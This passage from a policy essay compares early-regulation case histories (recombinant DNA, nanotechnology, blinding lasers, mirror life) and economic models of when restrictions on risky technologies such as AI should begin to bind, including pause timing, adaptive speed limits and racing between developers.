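Its recommendations were more careful. Companies would have to label products that contained nanomaterials and give their safety test results to the Food and Drug Administration, which would publish any clear evidence of harm. The study also supported more research on health effects. The government was spending about $35 million a year on this research, and some experts wanted between $50 million and $200 million. But the study opposed a moratorium that the campaign group Friends of the Earth had requested for personal care products such as sunscreens. It argued that a testing rule strict enough to stop the next asbestos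 could also delay thousands of harmless products.

As of 2026, neither extreme outcome has happened. Nobody can build an assembler, and "nanotechnology" mostly means better materials, better computer chips and better ways of delivering drugs, including the fatty particles in some Covid-19 vaccines. AI has advanced rapidly, but mainly because companies trained larger models on more data. There is little sign that the 2003 clause influenced the AI laws that came 20 years later. Congress noticed an important possibility but assigned it to officials whose job was to promote materials research.

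The early debate therefore took few resources and achieved little, though it did lead to some research on nanoparticle safety, which is useful whether or not anyone ever builds an assembler. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, many of the act's provisions have no end date, although its spending authorisations for the agencies ran out in 2008. If Congress had banned all nanoscale research in 2003, the ordinary benefits would have been lost, and as far as anyone can tell, there was no coming catastrophe for the ban to prevent.

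### Blinding laser weapons

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were working on lasers that could damage an enemy's sensors or eyes. Supporters argued that such weapons would protect their own troops, and that blinding a soldier was better than killing one. Opponents feared cheap, silent and portable weapons that could blind large numbers of people for life. Doctors had no effective treatment for laser burns to the retina.

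Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held a series of meetings between 1989 and 1991 with military officers, lawyers, eye specialists and psychologists. They knew more about these weapons than anyone knew about assemblers, because the weapons used familiar physics and doctors had already treated people with accidental laser injuries.

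At first the United States opposed a ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes, and a Chinese company began advertising a portable blinding laser. The Pentagon changed its policy that September. On 13 October, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an addition to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. It took effect in July 1998, about 12 years after Sweden and Switzerland first raised the issue.

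The ban is narrow. It forbids countries to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness in people who are not using binoculars or similar equipment. It does not cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily, or blindness as a side effect of a lawful use, such as attacking a sensor. It also does not prohibit countries from developing or making the banned weapons, and it has no inspection system.

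Governments probably agreed mainly because the ban was so narrow. They could keep the rangefinders and guidance systems they valued, and give up only a weapon that few of them had and none depended on. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to want a ban, since a weaker enemy could use a cheap laser to end the career of an expensively trained pilot. The harm was also easy to picture. Delegates had to decide only whether deliberately blinding people was acceptable, not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

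More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in the month it was adopted, and no army has openly fielded a weapon designed to blind. This is the best evidence in the four cases that an early decision changed what people built. But armies may also have lost interest because bullets are more reliable, and a country could easily break the rule by calling its weapon a dazzler. The early start mattered a great deal if agreement would have been harder after the first war with such weapons, as the history of atomic weapons suggests.

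### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed DNA. *Mirror life* would be an organism with all of these molecules reversed. None exists, and the first would most likely be a bacterium.

Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and others soon published warnings that a mirror organism might be immune to attack by normal life. Hardly anyone pursued the warnings. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Ornes reports that they were thrilled by the idea of mirror bacteria, which might manufacture long-lasting drugs and shed light on the origin of life. The foundation then awarded two grants worth nearly $4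 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, later observed that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room.

Those specialists turned out to be crucial. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. But the immune system must first detect an invader, using receptors shaped to fit normal molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the body undetected. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it either. It could use fewer nutrients than a normal bacterium, but a laboratory could engineer it to use more.

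From late 2023, a growing group of scientists tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. In December 2024, 38 of them published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that they had been sceptical of the danger at first and now wanted the work stopped. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that people could build mirror organisms in 10 to 30 years.

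Two of the signatories, Adamala and Glass, explained in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had been trying to develop a mirror cell themselves. They now think nobody should do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Giving up their own project doesn't prove that the danger is real, but it makes self-interest an unlikely explanation for their warning.

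Scientists have since met in several countries to discuss the risk. The National Academies published the discussions from one workshop, and kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports a conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they will not pay for research that leads to one. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

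The most concrete government step is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, which includes creating mirror organisms, according to a footnote. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the policy covers only federally funded work, and stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation, according to another footnote. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy. No government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September, when the Chinese site 虎嗅网 published *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

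That article also shows how a narrow ban can become tied to a much broader one and draw complaints that aren't really about mirror organisms. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, remain on hold under the same policy, although tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, said the wording was so uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

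#### The dissenters

The main scientific dissent comes from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) argues that dangerous organisms are so far off that restricting today's research would be premature, though he does not defend creating them. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) and is still years from finishing. A living mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of such components, all correctly assembled, and nobody has assembled even a normal self-replicating cell from its separate parts.

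Zhu also thinks the research is valuable. Mirror-image drugs last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, and dozens are already in development. Other possible products include calorie-free sugars and durable enzymes that break down plastic. Some chemists also say the danger may be overstated. Certain sugars on the surface of ordinary microbes come in both mirror-image forms, and the immune system can recognise both. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, told *Nature* that the risks deserve thought but that it is too early for restrictions, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that mirror life was about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue.

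In practice the two sides disagree most about mirror ribosomes. Kate Adamala, one of the leaders of the warning, would stop short of making one, because she thinks the remaining steps from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build a mirror ribosome because it could produce mirror-image drugs much faster. The US policy's footnote mentions only organisms, so it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

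They also disagree about whether there will be time to act later. Zhu proposes deciding on legal limits only once someone builds a normal self-replicating cell from its parts. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reply in effect that there are few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's milestone is a sensible warning sign if every route to a mirror cell passes through it, but some scientists think a laboratory might instead convert a normal cell step by step, which Zhu considers unproven. A ban on creating the organism itself would hardly affect Zhu's research, so the case for one is strong even if he is right about the timing. The case for banning mirror ribosomes is much less clear.

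Kalra and colleagues advise starting immediately on anything that takes a long time, such as legislation and treaties, and working with China from the beginning. If a mirror-life treaty took as long after the first warning as the ozone treaty did, it would take effect in mid-2039, almost five years after the earliest possible date for mirror life given in the 2024 paper.

### What the early starts have in common

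| Technology | Stage when debate began | What people restricted | What they gave up | How they could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | First experiments done, no products | Some experiments, then precautions for the rest | Some months of research, and longer for the riskiest work | The NIH could revise its guidelines |
| Molecular nanotechnology | An idea without a working method | Nothing | Some public money and attention | Nothing to reverse |
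| Blinding lasers | Prototypes | Use and transfer of one kind of weapon | A weapon of doubtful value | A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice |
| Mirror life | Some components made, organism 10 to 30 years away | US federal funding, and some private funding | So far, a few projects | Officials and funders can change their policies |

An earlier start did not always produce a better result. The nanotechnology debate began earliest relative to the technology and had the least effect, because nobody knew enough about assemblers to describe a useful rule. The laser talks began when experts could describe the weapon and its injuries precisely. Mirror life falls somewhere between these cases, because biologists can say quite exactly what they don't want anyone to build but don't know when it will be possible.

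The restrictions that worked were narrow, so people gave up little because of them. The 1974 letter named particular experiments, and the laser protocol did not restrict any other military lasers. A restriction is easier to keep narrow when the dangerous thing is separate from the useful one. For example, a drug company can sell mirror-image molecules without making a mirror bacterium. Drexler's assemblers could not be split this way, because their ability to copy themselves was the source of both the cheap goods and the grey goo.

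The recombinant DNA rules were easy to reverse partly because scientists could study weakened bacteria safely and learn that the rules were too strict. A ban on mirror life may be harder to lift, even if officials could easily change its wording, because nobody can test a mirror organism without making one. Experiments on how the immune system responds to separate mirror molecules could help show whether the ban is too strict. Supporters of the ban have good reason to support those experiments too, because without them a mistaken ban might never be corrected.

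Four cases chosen because they are well known can't show how often early debate succeeds. Early debates that led nowhere are easy to forget, and so are those about technologies that failed. None of these cases has led to a catastrophe, but that might have been true without the debate. If two thirds of frightening technologies turned out harmless whatever anyone did, the three older cases would all have ended safely by chance about 30% of the time. In all four cases, people began to argue when most of the profits were still years away. Asking a few laboratories to wait, or armies to give up a weapon they hardly had, is much easier than restricting something large companies already sell.

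## Deciding when restrictions should begin to bind

A legislature that started deliberating early still has to choose when, if ever, to make something illegal. A country may lose years of benefits for nothing if a restriction binds too soon, but the harm may already be permanent if it binds too late. The best date depends mainly on what people will learn in the meantime and what they have to do to learn it.

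### A two-period example

Suppose people could use an invented technology for two periods. There is a 95% chance that it is safe and yields a benefit of 10 in each period, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case full use brings no benefit and causes an irreversible loss of 300. Full use from the start has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300, or 4. Never using the technology has a value of 0, so an official who compares only these two policies will allow full use.

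Now suppose the government forbids the technology for one period, and scientists find out in that time whether it is safe. People use it in the second period only if it is safe, so the expected benefit is 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. The delay gives up 9.5 of expected benefit and avoids an expected loss of 15, so it is worth 5.5 more than going ahead.

If scientists learn nothing during the delay, the government faces the same 5% danger with only one period of benefit left. Using the technology would then be worth 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so the government would never allow it and the delay would be worth 0. If waiting has only some chance of revealing the truth, it is worth 9.5 times that chance, which is better than full use only if the chance is above about 42%.

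The government could also allow a trial at one-tenth scale. If the loss shrinks in proportion, the trial has an expected benefit of 0.95 and an expected loss of 1.5. If the trial reveals the truth, the second period is again worth 9.5, and the total after subtracting the expected loss is 8.95.

| Policy in the first period | What people learn from it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | The truth, but too late to avoid the loss | 4 |
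| Wait | The truth | 9.5 |
| Wait | Nothing | 0 |
| One-tenth trial | The truth | 8.95 |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the best policy differs. If time alone will reveal the danger, the government should wait. If only use will reveal it, the government should run a trial. If neither will reveal it in time, full use now is better than delay. Economists call the first case *learning by waiting* and the second *learning by doing*.

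A trial can be worthwhile even when the technology looks too dangerous to allow. Full use has negative value once the chance of danger exceeds about 6%, but a trial has positive value up to about 27%, because it can reveal the danger while doing only small harm. If the trial could cause the whole loss of 300, its value would be −4.55, and a ban would be better. A mirror bacterium might pose this problem, since a single escaped cell could multiply. So might a program that can copy itself, though most software does not.

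### The price of keeping a choice open

The 5.5 that the government gains by waiting comes from the option value that Arrow and Fisher described with their redwood forest. In the same year, 1974, the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result, showing that analysts who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible actions too often. The official who compared 4 with 0 made this mistake by ignoring what people would know by the second period.

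Sunstein turned the idea into an *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*. When a loss would be irreversible and regulators are unsure how likely it is or when it would come, they should be willing to pay to stay flexible while they learn. The principle is more useful than a general call for caution because it limits how much they should pay. In the example, if enforcing the delay cost more than 5.5, the government should go ahead.

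The principle favours waiting only when the expected loss avoided is larger than the expected benefit given up, so the possibility of an irreversible loss isn't enough. If the danger is unlikely, the loss must be very large compared with a period's benefit. With a 1% chance of danger instead of 5%, full use would be worth 16.8 and waiting for the truth only 9.9. The loss would have to exceed 990 for waiting to be better.

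A delay can itself be hard to reverse. Researchers may leave the field, investors may go elsewhere, or legislators may never get round to lifting the ban. If the one-period ban had a 60% chance of becoming permanent, waiting would be worth only 3.8, slightly less than full use. Anyone who proposes a temporary restriction should therefore be able to say how it will end.

### When time reveals the danger

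Most technologies can be adopted one industry at a time, so governments have more choices than full use, a trial or a ban. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly a society should spread a technology across its economy when people can learn about the danger only through the passage of time.

In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If so, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. In a disaster, a more capable technology does more damage.

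Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. For example, suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the danger has a 10% chance of becoming apparent each year. After 10 quiet years, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

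*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are a sector's output with the new and the old technology, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. *μ* is the chance that the new technology is dangerous, *λ* is the rate at which the danger becomes known if it exists, and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. *ρ* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the damage in the sector as a multiple of what the new technology produces there. The bracketed term is the present value of the old output the sector would lose, plus the damage in excess of the new output.

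As *μ* falls and the new technology's productivity advantage grows, the condition holds in more sectors. The least dangerous sectors should switch first. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The only reason for this caution is irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one.

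One counterintuitive result is that people should often adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Suppose the new technology is already twice as productive as the old one, *μ* and *λ* are both 10%, half of all sectors would be stuck, the discount rate is 5% and the old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new technology grows at 3% a year, sectors should use it wherever the damage would be less than 2.7 times its output. The limit falls to 1.8 times if it grows at 4%, and to 1.4 times at 4.5%. Faster growth makes the eventual damage larger. It also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of that value. Early on, faster growth can instead justify faster adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

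Companies will adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-produced disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. Acemoglu and Lensman find that governments that can't set such taxes can still do some good by banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough. These bans would apply from the beginning and end at different times, whereas people usually imagine a law that starts when the danger becomes clear.

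The model suits serious harms that a society would survive, such as mass unemployment or more damaging cyberattacks. It treats damage as lost output and assumes that people are neutral towards risk, so it gives no extra weight to extinction. It also assumes that people learn equally fast however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay relies heavily on that assumption, which they defend by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

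### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed the opposite. In his two-period model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and the more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover it before the second.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, does damage of 40 per period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The best amount of use in the first period is then:

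| Chance that it is harmful | If use teaches nothing | If people can stop later | If people can't stop later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

These figures come directly from the payoffs in Gans's model because the formulas in the January 2024 draft contain some mistakes. For a technology that people can stop using, the draft's formula implies that full use is justified up to a 61% chance of harm, but the limit calculated from the payoffs is 39%.

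Even 39% is well above the 25% chance of harm at which the technology would stop being worthwhile if nobody could learn from using it. Between those figures, people should accept an expected loss in the first period because they learn from using the technology whether to continue, and they would learn nothing from a pause. When people can't reverse their use, they should be more careful, but at a 28% chance of harm some use is still better than none.

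Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about a matter of fact, and the answer probably differs from one harm to another. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone write malicious software, but such tests are unlikely to show how ten years with a chatbot affects teenagers' friendships. A government has a reasonable case for delaying a product whose harms can be tested in a laboratory, provided that someone does the tests. When the harms are hard to test that way, it would learn more from limited, reversible use, such as in a few schools.

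Gans also warns that the prospect of regulation can discourage invention, and cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. A restriction announced years in advance can therefore discourage invention before it takes effect.

The argument for faster use doesn't apply to every extreme outcome. Gans considers harms such as job losses and misinformation, after which people can still change course. If using the technology in the first period killed everyone, no one would be left to apply the lesson in the second. When that is possible, learning by doing is useful only if people can learn from a version too weak to cause the catastrophe, and if at least some of what they learn applies to the stronger version.

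### A limit that rises as people learn

In practice people learn in both ways, and the company building a technology usually learns more than the regulator and may not share what it learns. The company also has a reason to continue when society would prefer it to stop, since it may collect much of the profit and pay for little of the damage.

A tax on development may not solve this. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a company that learns only by developing its technology, while the regulator has no idea what it will learn or how fast. With a simple tax, the worst case is "weak optimism", in which each stage without a disaster makes the company slightly more hopeful, enough for it to continue but not enough for society to want it to. A fixed quota prevents this. Below the quota, the regulator charges nothing extra for further development, so a company that discovers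 a danger has no artificial reason to ignore it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the result to companies that learn by waiting as well as by doing. Let ℓₜ be the scale of the technology in period *t*, which cannot fall over time. The technology is either good (*θ* = 1) or bad (*θ* = 0), and *v*(*θ*, ℓ) is what society gains or loses in a period. Increasing the scale raises *v* if the technology is good and lowers it if it is bad. The company's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex and *g*(0) = 0, so the company is at least as willing to gamble on the technology as society is.

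The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what regulators will know at each stage. This path, L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … ≤ L_T, maximises the expected sum of *β*ᵗ⁻¹*v*(*θ*, ℓₜ), where *β* discounts later periods. The regulator then lets the company choose any ℓₜ ≤ Lₜ and imposes a prohibitive penalty if it goes further. This is an *adaptive speed limit*, because Lₜ depends on what the regulator has learned by then. A company that held back last year may still catch up to this year's limit.

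**Theorem 1.** No rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. In symbols, write *φ* for a rule, *F* for the company's information, which includes everything the regulator knows, and *U* for its preferences. The speed limit *φ*\* solves:

max over *φ* of [ min over *F* and *U* of E( Σₜ *β*ᵗ⁻¹*v*(*θ*, ℓₜ) ) ]

where ℓₜ is now the scale the company chooses under that rule.

The first part of the proof shows that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would get by controlling the technology itself. A guarantee must hold in every possible case, including the one where the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator could have ordered whatever the company does, so no rule can do better than direct control.

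The second part shows that the speed limit always does at least this well. Under the limit, a company can depart from the regulator's path only by going more slowly. In the two-period example, suppose the company receives the full benefit of 10 but would bear only 30 of the 300 loss. With one period left, it would stop voluntarily only if it thought the chance of danger was above 25%, whereas society would want to stop above about 3%. If the company holds back, it must have learned something bad enough that society would want it to hold back too. The general proof compares a lower scale with a higher one and shows that society's gain from the lower scale is at least the company's gain divided by *g*′(0), the slope of *g* just above zero. Most of the proof shows that this remains true when holding back today also keeps open the choice to stop tomorrow.

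**Theorem 2.** If the technology can take only finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this best worst case. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where some replacement rule would do at least as well against every possible company and better against at least one.

Other rules can match the guarantee in Theorem 1, but only if they impose the same limit and do not penalise a company for going all the way up to it. Some of these rules in effect reward the company for approaching the limit. Once development is under way, the regulator would do better to remove that reward, because a company that received bad news would then be freer to stop early. A company that expected this would not believe that the regulator would keep the original rule. After the regulator removes every such reward, only the plain limit remains.

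Theorem 1 uses a form of maximin, but more sensibly than a ban on anything that might go wrong. The regulator still uses probabilities to judge how dangerous the technology is and how high to set the limit. It assumes the worst only about what the company knows and wants, which it may have no way to estimate.

The result also assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of a technology, can enforce the limit, and deals with only one company. The theorems don't determine where the limit should be. The guarantee holds only relative to what officials believe, so if they greatly overestimate the danger, the best path they can see may be to allow nothing for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 call for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot. That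 is some evidence about the value of learning by doing, but a gamble that turned out well may still have been a bad one, as with the Trinity test.

### Promising both low risk and a short delay

A delay also gives people time to make a technology safer, and proposals to slow AI usually rely on this. Supporters of these proposals tend to promise that the risk will stay below some level and that the delay will be short enough to keep a rival from taking the lead. Gan's model of risk ceilings and deadlines shows why a regulator may be unable to promise both. In that model, safety research had to halve the danger almost six times.

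Suppose the final system would carry a monthly danger of *h* without safety research, and the regulator wants to keep that danger below *c*. Let *m* be the fastest rate at which safety research could reduce the danger if it were as productive as expected, and let *a* be its actual productivity as a fraction of expected productivity. Reducing the danger from *h* to *c* then takes at least ln(*h*/*c*) / (*a* × *m*) months. In Gan's scenario, *h* is 57 times *c* and *m* is 0.236 a month. If *a* is one half, the research takes at least 34 months, but the company has only 30. If *a* could be arbitrarily close to zero, the research could take arbitrarily long. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if it has evidence that *a* is above some minimum.

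Without that evidence, the regulator has to choose between a predictable risk and a predictable delay. If it fixes the monthly risk, the delay varies with productivity. A limit designed to use up 12 months of a company's lead would use 25 months if productivity is half what was expected, and 52 months if it is a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes how the company divides its computing power, it can predict the dates but not the risk.

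The policy that reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% works because computing power keeps growing during the delay. For the first year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. By the end of that year, its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Customers receive nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the five-year value, because most of that value comes in the later years, when there is far more computing power. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the expected level, the smallest loss to customers under a policy of this kind would be 4.1%.

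The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. In the basic scenario, a year's pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if the company moves its development resources into safety research. If the company keeps only its usual safety effort, a pause after about month 16 of the 18-month schedule does more harm than good, because the existing system is already dangerous to keep running and there is little development left to make safer. If stronger systems make safety research much more productive and early discoveries become obsolete, the best time to start a pause moves to about month nine. If safety research achieves nothing, one of the slowdowns Gan considers raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems.

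The 75% is an assumption, and it is much higher than the probability of catastrophe in most of these decision problems. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. He reports that the productivity requirements stay the same if he replaces the 75% with 25%, 10% or 5%, but that is because he lowers the permitted risk in proportion.

The conclusion would change if the permitted risk stayed the same. Gan's limit is about 4.9% a month for three companies together. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 1%, and the danger at every stage shrank in proportion, the risk would peak at about 4% a month even without any safety research, so the limit would never bind. The figures of 8% and 75% therefore don't support restricting a technology that is thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

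### Rivals who do not wait

The analysis so far has considered a single regulator, but another country or company may go ahead while one waits. Suppose two countries each face the choice in the two-period example, and if either causes the loss of 300, both suffer it in full. If both wait and learn the truth, each expects 9.5. If both go ahead, each expects 4. If only one goes ahead, it also expects 4, while the country that waits expects −5.5, because it bears the same danger and misses a period of benefit.

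Each country therefore wants to wait if it expects the other to wait. With these payoffs, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival goes ahead is below about 37%. The obstacle is distrust, so inspections or other evidence that the rival has stopped could be enough to persuade both to wait. But if the first to use the technology also wins a lasting advantage worth more than 5.5, each country will want to go ahead even if it is sure the other will wait. An agreement then needs penalties as well as inspections.

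An impatient rival can be useful if the loss would fall only on the country that used the technology. The other country could wait, watch, and still expect 9.5. Similar reasoning may justify a cautious medicines regulator in letting patients in other countries try a drug first, though this is unfair to those patients, and everyone loses if all regulators wait.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a race between three AI companies might make. It starts from the same scenario, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, the companies would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

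The racing companies move faster partly because each counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, although a catastrophe would destroy all three. Moving faster also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize that someone will win in any case. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated danger by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of at least about 0.083, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 0.075. That share is large partly because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

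If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so the total risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. A company that promised to go slowly would also have a reason to break its promise. A restriction should therefore begin to bind all the main competitors at the same time, if a government has authority over them. In Gan's model, sharing all discoveries immediately would also remove the incentive to race, since nobody could get ahead. But it would give the same discoveries to foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

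Foreign rivals may limit how long even a common rule can last. If the rule can delay the technology by at most 12 months, the best common pace takes 30 months and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, assuming the companies keep spending 5% of their computing power on safety. Gan's other model also allows 30 months, but the company puts every resource it can spare into safety research, which leaves a risk of about 2% at the same research productivity. With a rival a year behind, how the companies use that year affects the risk more than the delay itself does.

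## Choosing measures and writing them into law in stages

A government that can delay a technology only briefly, or doesn't yet know whether it should, can still adopt *robust measures* at once. These are measures worth having whether or not the extreme outcome arrives. The government can also write more burdensome measures into law so that they take effect only after specified events.

### Measures worth having in any future

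Gathering information is usually the least burdensome first step. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but prepare to regulate it well. One of their examples is a US proposal that would have made developers report safety test results and security measures for their most advanced models. Officials later dropped it. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

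Employees often know about a danger before officials do. Whistleblower laws commonly protect only people who report a breach of the law, so they do little for someone who reports that a new technology is dangerous but legal. American railway workers, by contrast, are protected when they report any hazardous safety condition. Winter and Bullock want similar protection for AI workers. They point out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal.

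Governments also need people who can understand the reports. Private companies may pay AI specialists many times a government salary, so Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. Emergency capacity, such as vaccine factories and backup power, is useful against many dangers, including old ones.

Protective research can change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this strategy, *differential technological development*, in 2002. Governments speed up defences and, where they can, slow down the technologies those defences protect against. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 3% chance of arriving each year and a defence against it has a 6% chance. The dangerous technology then arrives first about a third of the time. If extra funding doubles the defence's chance to 12%, the dangerous technology arrives first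 only a fifth of the time, even if work on it continues. The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

Before funding such preparation, officials have to ask how much risk each programme would remove. If a programme has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by 0.001 percentage points, it prevents 170 deaths in expectation and is worth $1.7 billion at $10 million per life. That is a lot of money for a team of experts, but Winter and Bullock go too far in arguing that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount because even a 5% chance of improving a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution would repay the cost.

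### Resilience and what it cannot absorb

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI policy should rely mainly on *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. People build this capacity in advance to limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor build on Marchant and Stevens (2017), who recommend resilience for technologies whose risks nobody can predict.

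Narayanan and Kapoor call three groups of measures "no regret" policies. Governments can strengthen institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They can build knowledge through research, transparency rules and technical staff. They can create defences such as early warning systems, accident reporting and legal protection for researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously add a fourth group, which includes promoting competition and letting companies release models that anyone can download and modify. They admit that the measures in this fourth group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists.

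They mainly criticise *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on openly released models. They think it will fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Nonproliferation could also make society more fragile. If thousands of applications depend on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defences closer to the harm can work even when the knowledge is widespread. For example, restricting access to dangerous biological materials hinders a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

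The obvious objection to relying on resilience is that no one can recover from extinction. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects to labelling some risks speculative and giving them low priority, and to delaying preparation for dangers that aren't yet immediate.

This reply justifies restriction only if the restriction would work. A ban that foreign laboratories ignore doesn't prevent an irreversible loss, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objections still count. But their fourth group of measures includes encouraging open release, which conflicts with their advice that governments be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A government that wants to be able to change course can adopt the first three groups immediately and should be slower to encourage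 open release of the most capable models.

Resilience also has to be built before anyone can rely on it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Those who oppose restrictions and propose resilience instead should therefore ask for a budget to build it.

### Asteroids and thresholds agreed in advance

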